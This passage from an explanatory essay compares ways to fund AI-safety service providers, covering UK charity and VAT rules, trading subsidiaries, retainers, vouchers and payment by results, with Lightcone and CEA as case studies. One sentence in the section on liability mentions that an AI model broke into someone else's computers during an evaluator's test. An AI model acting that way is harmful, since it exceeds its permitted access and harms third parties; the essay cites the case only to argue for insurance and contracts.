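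A UK charity may do free work for a for-profit company, or for a nonprofit that isn't a registered charity, if the work furthers the charity's own purposes and any private benefit is incidental. The series also suggested that such work was probably not allowed, which overstates the restriction. For example, testing a company's model and publishing the results could advance education, but improving the company's sales website would not, even if the company did a lot of good. The client's legal status therefore matters less than the work's purpose, although an agency whose only purpose is to make charities more efficient would have little reason to serve anyone else.

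A UK charity normally pays no tax on profits from selling services that carry out its purposes, provided it uses the profits for those purposes. Profits from other sales are exempt only if those sales stay within a limit, which since April 2019 has been £8,000 a year or 25% of the charity's income, whichever is more, up to a maximum of £80,000. A charity with an income of £200,000 could therefore have £50,000 of such sales. If it goes over the limit, all the profit from these sales is taxable, not just the excess.

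To sell more, charities usually set up a trading subsidiary, a company they own. Suppose a subsidiary makes £300,000 in profit by selling monitoring software. At the main corporation tax rate of 25%, it would owe £75,000. If it donates the whole profit to its parent charity within nine months of the end of its financial year, it owes nothing, but it then has no profit left to spend on growth. The charity can lend it money or buy more of its shares, but only on terms that make sense for the charity as an investor. The charity also has to charge the subsidiary for any staff and offices they share, because otherwise donations would subsidise a business.

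A founder who wants a company with stricter limits than a Delaware PBC can form a UK community interest company. The law requires the company to use its assets for community purposes and limits dividends to 35% of distributable profits. A community interest company can't be a charity, and it pays tax like other companies.

### The VAT on a £10,000 service

UK businesses must register for VAT when their taxable sales pass a threshold, set at £90,000 a year in April 2024. A registered agency adds 20% to its prices, so a £10,000 engineering job costs the client £12,000. The agency passes the £2,000 on to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, after deducting the VAT on its own purchases.

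People discussing the 2021 agency series disagreed about whether a charity could reclaim this £2,000. The author first assumed that donor funding would avoid a real loss. A reader replied that charities in Germany recover VAT as businesses do, and asked whether British charities could too. The author agreed, but thought this would help only registered charities.

Under the Value Added Tax Act 1994, clients can recover the VAT on a purchase to the extent that they use it to make taxable sales of their own, whether or not they are charities. Free services paid for by donations are not sales, so a charity can't recover VAT on what it buys to provide them. It also can't recover VAT on purchases for VAT-exempt sales, which include some kinds of education. The government refunds VAT to a few kinds of charity, such as hospices and air ambulances, but not to AI safety organisations.

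| Registered client | VAT it can recover | Final cost of the service |
|---|---|---|
| A business that makes only taxable sales | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| A charity that uses half the work for taxable sales and half for free services | £1,000 | £11,000 |
| A charity that uses all the work for free services | Nothing | £12,000 |

Most donor-funded safety organisations resemble the charity in the last row. A free agency does save them VAT, because it makes no sale and so charges none. They don't save the full £2,000, though, because the agency can't recover the VAT on its own purchases.

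Suppose the £10,000 job consists of £8,000 in wages, which carry no VAT, and £2,000 in software and equipment, on which suppliers charge £400 in VAT. An agency that charges its clients recovers the £400, but a free agency doesn't, so the work costs its donors £10,400. This is £1,600 less than the £12,000 the charity in the last row would pay. If the free agency hired VAT-registered contractors to do the whole job for £10,000 plus VAT, it would also pay £12,000.

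VAT treatment also depends on the donor's agreement with the agency. A true grant is not payment for a service, even if the donor asks for reports on how the agency used it. If the donor orders a particular job for a named organisation, HMRC may treat the money as the price of that job and require VAT on it. A retainer that gives several organisations the right to a certain number of hours would almost certainly be a sale. According to the series, that arrangement would probably lose the VAT benefit as well.

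### What each model needs to start

A free service still needs a written agreement and insurance. If an evaluator's free test lets an AI model break into somebody else's computers, as happened in Irregular's paid tests, the victim can seek compensation from the evaluator regardless of who paid for the test. The agreement should specify what the evaluator may access, who owns the results, who may publish them and who pays if something goes wrong.

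The IRS can also take a long time to decide on an exemption when it has doubts. It received the steel auditor's application in August 1995 and gave its final refusal in February 1999. A new US charity that applies within 27 months of forming can usually have its exemption backdated to the day it was formed, but cautious donors may want to wait for the decision. The times in the table are rough and assume a straightforward case.

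| Model | Registration | Board | Accounts | Contracts | Liability cover | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-funded Delaware PBC | State charter that names a public benefit | At least one director | Company tax returns; report to shareholders every two years | Customer contracts with a price, scope and limit on liability | Professional and cyber insurance, which large customers may demand | Days |
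| Donor-funded US charity | State charter, IRS application and, in many states, registration to raise funds | State law sets the minimum; most members should be independent | Yearly IRS return, open to the public | Grant agreements, and terms for users even if they pay nothing | Cover for directors, staff and the service itself | Several months or more |
| US project with a fiscal sponsor | None of its own if it is part of the sponsor | The sponsor's board | The sponsor keeps them | Sponsorship agreement; the sponsor signs with users | The sponsor's policy, if it covers this kind of work | Weeks |
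| Donor-funded charity in England or Wales | Charity Commission | Usually at least three trustees, mostly unpaid | Yearly accounts; larger charities need an outside check | Grant agreements and terms for users | Cover for trustees, staff and the service itself | Several months |
| UK charity's trading subsidiary | Companies House, HMRC and, above the threshold, VAT | At least one director, preferably with someone who isn't a trustee | Its own accounts and tax return | Customer contracts, and an agreement with the charity on shared costs | Its own policy | Days, once the charity exists |

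## Combining fees and donations

A provider can combine fees and donations. *Part 3* of the 2021 series on a free software agency is sceptical of this. It argues that an agency that needs fees to stay open will always have a reason to look for paying work, even when unpaid work would do more good. It would accept a mixture mainly as a fallback, if donors offered some money but not enough.

### Prices that vary with the user's means

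A provider can charge rich users more than poor ones and ask donors to cover any shortfall. The simplest way is to give discounts to groups that are usually short of money. A commenter on *Problems with free services for EA projects* describes charging market rates for a newsletter, with exceptions for students and for people who have taken a demanding pledge to donate.

Discounts work well for products that cost nothing to copy, such as the subscription described earlier. Its $10 price excluded someone who valued it at $8. If two other people would pay up to $15 and $10, the provider earns $20 by charging everyone $10. If the person who valued it at $8 qualifies for a student price of $8, the provider earns $28 and excludes nobody.

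Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, California, sets its prices case by case. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* gives a guide price of $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats. Groups whose work the venue's staff consider good for the world may pay much less, or nothing. Clients whose alternatives are much more expensive may pay more than the guide price, because the staff try to split the difference between the venue's costs and its value to the client. In a hypothetical case where hosting one person for a day costs Lighthaven $100 and is worth $300 to a company, the company would pay $200. If the company knew this rule, it could claim that the value was only $160 and pay $130.

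Lighthaven's staff consider both how much good an event would do and what the client can pay. Ability to pay isn't enough by itself. In Case 2 of the earlier three-user example, charging each user what it could afford would raise some money but would still admit the laboratory, whose work was not worth the cost of serving it.

### Full-price clients who pay for free ones

An agency could sell its time to ordinary businesses at a profit and spend the profit on free work for safety organisations that it chooses. If an hour costs *c* to provide and sells for *p*, the agency can give away a fraction 1 − *c*/*p* of its hours. If an hour costs $100, the agency can give away a third of its hours when it charges $150, or a sixth when it charges $120.

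*Part 3* calls splitting an agency's time between paid and free work a poor compromise. The agency would have to compete with firms that put all their profits into salaries and marketing. The split also makes sense only if the first few hours of free work are very valuable and further hours soon become worth less than the money they could earn. And when a large client leaves, staff will probably spend the hours set aside for free work looking for another one.

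A higher fee doesn't always mean the agency does more good, even if it spends all its profits well. Another commenter on *Problems with free services for EA projects* points out that a client keeps any value above the price it pays. Suppose the agency can sell an hour to a bank for $100 or to a safety laboratory for $80, and the hour is worth $150 to the laboratory. Selling to the laboratory gives the agency $80 and leaves the laboratory $70 better off, a total of $150 for safety work, compared with $100 from selling to the bank.

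In March 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered paid software work with a mild form of cross-subsidy. Its team preferred high-impact projects but would also consider other clients, charging them more to help fund CEA. The offer doesn't include prices or the share of the team's budget that fees covered. The team chose projects based on their expected income, their expected impact and how well they suited its skills, so paying more wasn't enough to get help.

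### Lighthaven and LessWrong

The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both Lighthaven, a venue with paying guests, and LessWrong, a free online forum where people discuss AI safety. In 2025, donors supported both, rather than the venue's fees supporting the forum.

| Activity in 2025 | Covered by fees and sponsorship | Rest of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven | $3.2 million of $3.6 million (89%) | About $400,000 in donations |
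| LessOnline, a conference for writers | All of it, with $50,000 to $100,000 left over | Nothing |
| Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency | Nearly all of it, from 41 participants and from sponsors | A small shortfall |
| LessWrong and other projects | Very little | About $1.7 million in donations |

Lighthaven's income covered about 60% of Lightcone's spending, excluding an interest payment postponed from 2024. The venue would have made a surplus of about $600,000 without its $1 million in mortgage interest, so donors were in effect helping to pay for the buildings. The conference's profit was useful, but it would cover less than 6% of the cost of LessWrong and the other projects.

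Lighthaven's income is especially valuable to Lightcone because, by its own account, several institutional donors have reduced or ended their support for political or institutional reasons. But the venue is also a risk, because its mortgage interest doesn't fall when bookings do, and one bad year could use up donations meant for the forum. In December 2025, Lightcone said it expected to close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had recorded about $1.46 million of its $2 million goal by June 2026.

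### Retainers from several organisations

Organisations that need an engineer only now and then could each pay an agency a regular fee, called a retainer, for help when they need it. The agency would get a steady income without relying on one large donor, and the organisations wouldn't have to negotiate a contract for every job.

*Part 3* points out that much depends on how the agency divides its time. If every client expects hours in proportion to what it pays, the agency is almost the same as one that sells its time at a discount. If the clients let the agency choose the most valuable projects, it works more like a donor-funded one.

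The series also suggests a compromise, in which retainers buy votes on what the agency does and each extra vote costs more than the last. Under this system, called quadratic voting, ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. If one vote costs $1,000, a laboratory that pays $100,000 gets 10 votes, and four smaller ones that pay $25,000 each get 5 votes apiece. The large laboratory provides half the money but has only a third of the votes. It could cheat by splitting its payment between two subsidiaries, which would each get 7 votes for $50,000, or 14 in total.

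Flat retainers are also a bad deal for organisations that need little help. In another invented example, five organisations each pay $4,000 a month and use 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70 hours. Each hour costs the agency $100, so it breaks even. The two lightest users could buy the same hours elsewhere for $1,000 and $2,000, so they leave. The other three would each have to pay about $5,700 to cover the agency's costs, so the one that uses 40 hours leaves too. The agency could prevent this by charging a small retainer for being available and then billing for each hour.

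### Vouchers

A donor can give a research group a voucher for a certain kind of service, such as engineering, and let the group choose the provider. Creative Credits, the British scheme described earlier, worked this way, though its measurable benefits had disappeared after a year.

Vouchers suit a donor who thinks that groups undervalue a service. A commenter on *Problems with free services for EA projects* finds it quite plausible that buyers sometimes make systematic mistakes about a service's value, but adds that a provider who says this about its own work has a conflict of interest and needs an independent check. A donor with no stake in any of the providers doesn't have this conflict. With vouchers, providers also still have to compete for customers.

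Vouchers work badly when there are few providers. Suppose only one firm can do a certain kind of model testing, and it normally charges $8,000. If its customers all have $10,000 vouchers that they can't spend on anything else, it can raise its price to $10,000 without losing any of them. Donors could accept this for a few years if the higher price attracted new providers. Otherwise, they could negotiate a price with the firm or ask each customer to pay part of the bill.

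Donors also need to define what the voucher covers. A loose definition may allow a group to spend an engineering voucher on new laptops, while a strict one may prevent it from hiring an excellent engineer who isn't on the donor's list.

### Grants that users may spend on services

A donor who makes an unrestricted grant chooses which group to fund and leaves all other decisions to the group. Some projects with their own budgets buy services. For example, Caleb Parikh hired CEA's team for work on a grantmaking project, and said afterwards that he would be happy to work with the team again.

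But money doesn't remove every obstacle to getting help. According to CEA, most of its first three projects would have moved much more slowly without its team, and some might not have happened. In some cases, the people in charge were too busy to find an engineer and explain the work, and a grant wouldn't have given them the time.

### Three uses of the same $10,000

Suppose a donor wants to help a small research group whose experiments run slowly. The donor can give the group $10,000 in cash, give it a $10,000 engineering voucher, or pay an engineering service to give it 100 hours of free help. The group needs only about 60 hours, at $100 an hour.

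| | Cash | Voucher | Free service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the group needs engineering | The group | The donor | The donor and the provider |
| Who chooses the engineers | The group | The group | The provider |
| What the donor has to assume | The group knows what it needs and can find it | The group needs engineering and can recognise good engineers | The provider is competent and can tell what the group needs |
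| What happens to the other $4,000 | The group buys computing power | The group buys 40 more hours that it hardly needs | The engineers spend 40 hours on another client |

The group has little reason to leave part of the voucher unspent, since even a slightly useful hour is better than nothing.

To compare the results, suppose that each of the first 60 hours is worth $150 to the group, and each later hour is worth $40. The first $4,000 of computing power is worth $5,000 to the group, and the next $6,000 is worth only $3,000. The free service's next client would gain $100 from each hour. These invented figures leave out the cost of applications and paperwork.

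| Situation | Cash | Voucher | Free service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses well | $14,000 | $10,600 | $13,000 |
| The group overlooks the problem with its code and would spend cash only on computing power | $8,000 | $10,600 | $13,000 |
| The group would hire engineers whose work is worth half as much | $9,500 | $5,300 | $13,000 |
| The free service's engineers do work worth half as much | $14,000 | $10,600 | $6,500 |

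Cash does the most good if the group knows what it needs and can find it. The free service does better when the group misjudges its needs or its engineers, but $4,000 of the service's $13,000 is for 40 hours that go to the next client. If no other client could use those hours well, the service's advantage over the voucher would be much less certain.

The voucher is best only when the donor is right about what the group needs, the group can choose a good engineer, and the free alternative is poor. Letting the group keep half of any unspent money as cash would improve the design. The group would then stop after 60 hours, because the last 40 hours would be worth only $1,600 to it, while the $2,000 of computing power it could buy instead would be worth $2,500. The donor would get the other $2,000 back.

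### Payment after results are known

A provider can also agree to be paid later, once people can see whether its work was useful. Manifund suggests that training programmes could use income share agreements, in which students pay part of their later salaries, or could charge the organisations that recruit their graduates.

Suppose a course costs $5,000 per student, and graduates who find a job in AI safety pay 5% of their salary for two years. If six out of ten find jobs at $100,000 a year, each of the six pays $10,000, which averages $6,000 per student and covers the cost. Students without savings can take the course, and the provider loses money if it teaches badly. But a graduate who earns $300,000 at a frontier developer pays $30,000, while one who earns $50,000 at a university pays $5,000. This gives the provider a reason to prefer students who want to work for developers, even if the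 university's research would do more for safety. A fixed payment for every graduate who finds a relevant job would remove that incentive.

With payment by results, someone also has to fund the course before any graduates have jobs, and the provider bears the risk of failure. If a tool costs $20,000 to build and has an even chance of success, a donor who pays only for success must offer at least $40,000 for the provider to break even on average. A small provider that couldn't survive one failure would probably choose easier projects. Payment by results is unsuitable for evaluators, because a developer could use it to buy a favourable report.

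Users could decide what to pay after they benefit. Lightcone asks people who have gained from its work to donate. In the discussion of *Problems with free services for EA projects*, one reader suggested something similar for people who do useful unpaid work on the movement's forum. Another replied that better-paid readers would have more influence over what such people worked on. For example, if everyone gave 0.03% of their salary, someone earning $200,000 in AI safety would give $60, and someone earning $70,000 in global health would give $21.

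Manifund's 5% fee is a kind of payment by results, because Manifund earns it only when a donation goes through its platform. To raise $100,000 of its budget from fees, it needs $2 million in donations. Manifund would rather have its usefulness tested this way than by an overworked junior grantmaker's estimate of its value.

Manifund's 5% fee depends on the size of the donation, not on what the project achieves. A $1 million donation to a mediocre project brings in $50,000, and a $20,000 donation to an excellent one brings in $1,000. Manifund also earns nothing if it persuades a donor to wait for a better project. The fee shows that people want the platform, but donors still need other evidence that their money is doing good.

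### Whether fees draw staff away

Lightcone is the best available test of the claim that staff time will shift to work that earns fees. Its venue, Lighthaven, had its busiest year in 2025, and outside organisations ran almost all of the events there. Yet Lightcone also spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding the software for LessWrong, which earns it very little. It handles donations and accounts for several smaller projects too, mostly without charge. These projects received around $1 million in 2025, so at the usual rates of 6% to 12%, Lightcone passed up roughly $60,000 to $120,000 in fees, which an organisation that always put fees first would probably have collected.

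Some of its paid work also helped the free website. Participants in the Inkhaven residency had to publish something every day, and in November 2025 they wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong. On average, readers gave their posts nearly twice as many points as other people's. The participants were already experienced writers, so the residency was not the only reason for these results.

CEA's forum did lose staff. In *Sarah Cheng's quick takes*, Cheng lists outside partnerships among the things that affected how much time the team had for the forum. But *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), her account of leaving CEA after running the team, attributes the large cuts to CEA's decision to concentrate on growth, including its newsletter and a list of job opportunities. About half of the team's design and engineering time went to other parts of the organisation. The forum had the equivalent of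 about five full-time staff before the cuts, about two after them, and a little over one and a half in 2026. Cheng doesn't mention paying clients. Donor-funded staff can therefore lose time for a project because their managers have other priorities, even without any pressure from fees.

These examples don't disprove the series' warning. Manifund charges for the work it exists to do, and Inkhaven's customers paid to write posts that others could read for free. An agency that funded its safety work by building websites for banks would face a much sharper conflict. Donors could reduce that conflict by paying for a fixed number of engineering hours each week that the agency may not sell, and by asking for a record of how the engineers spent them.
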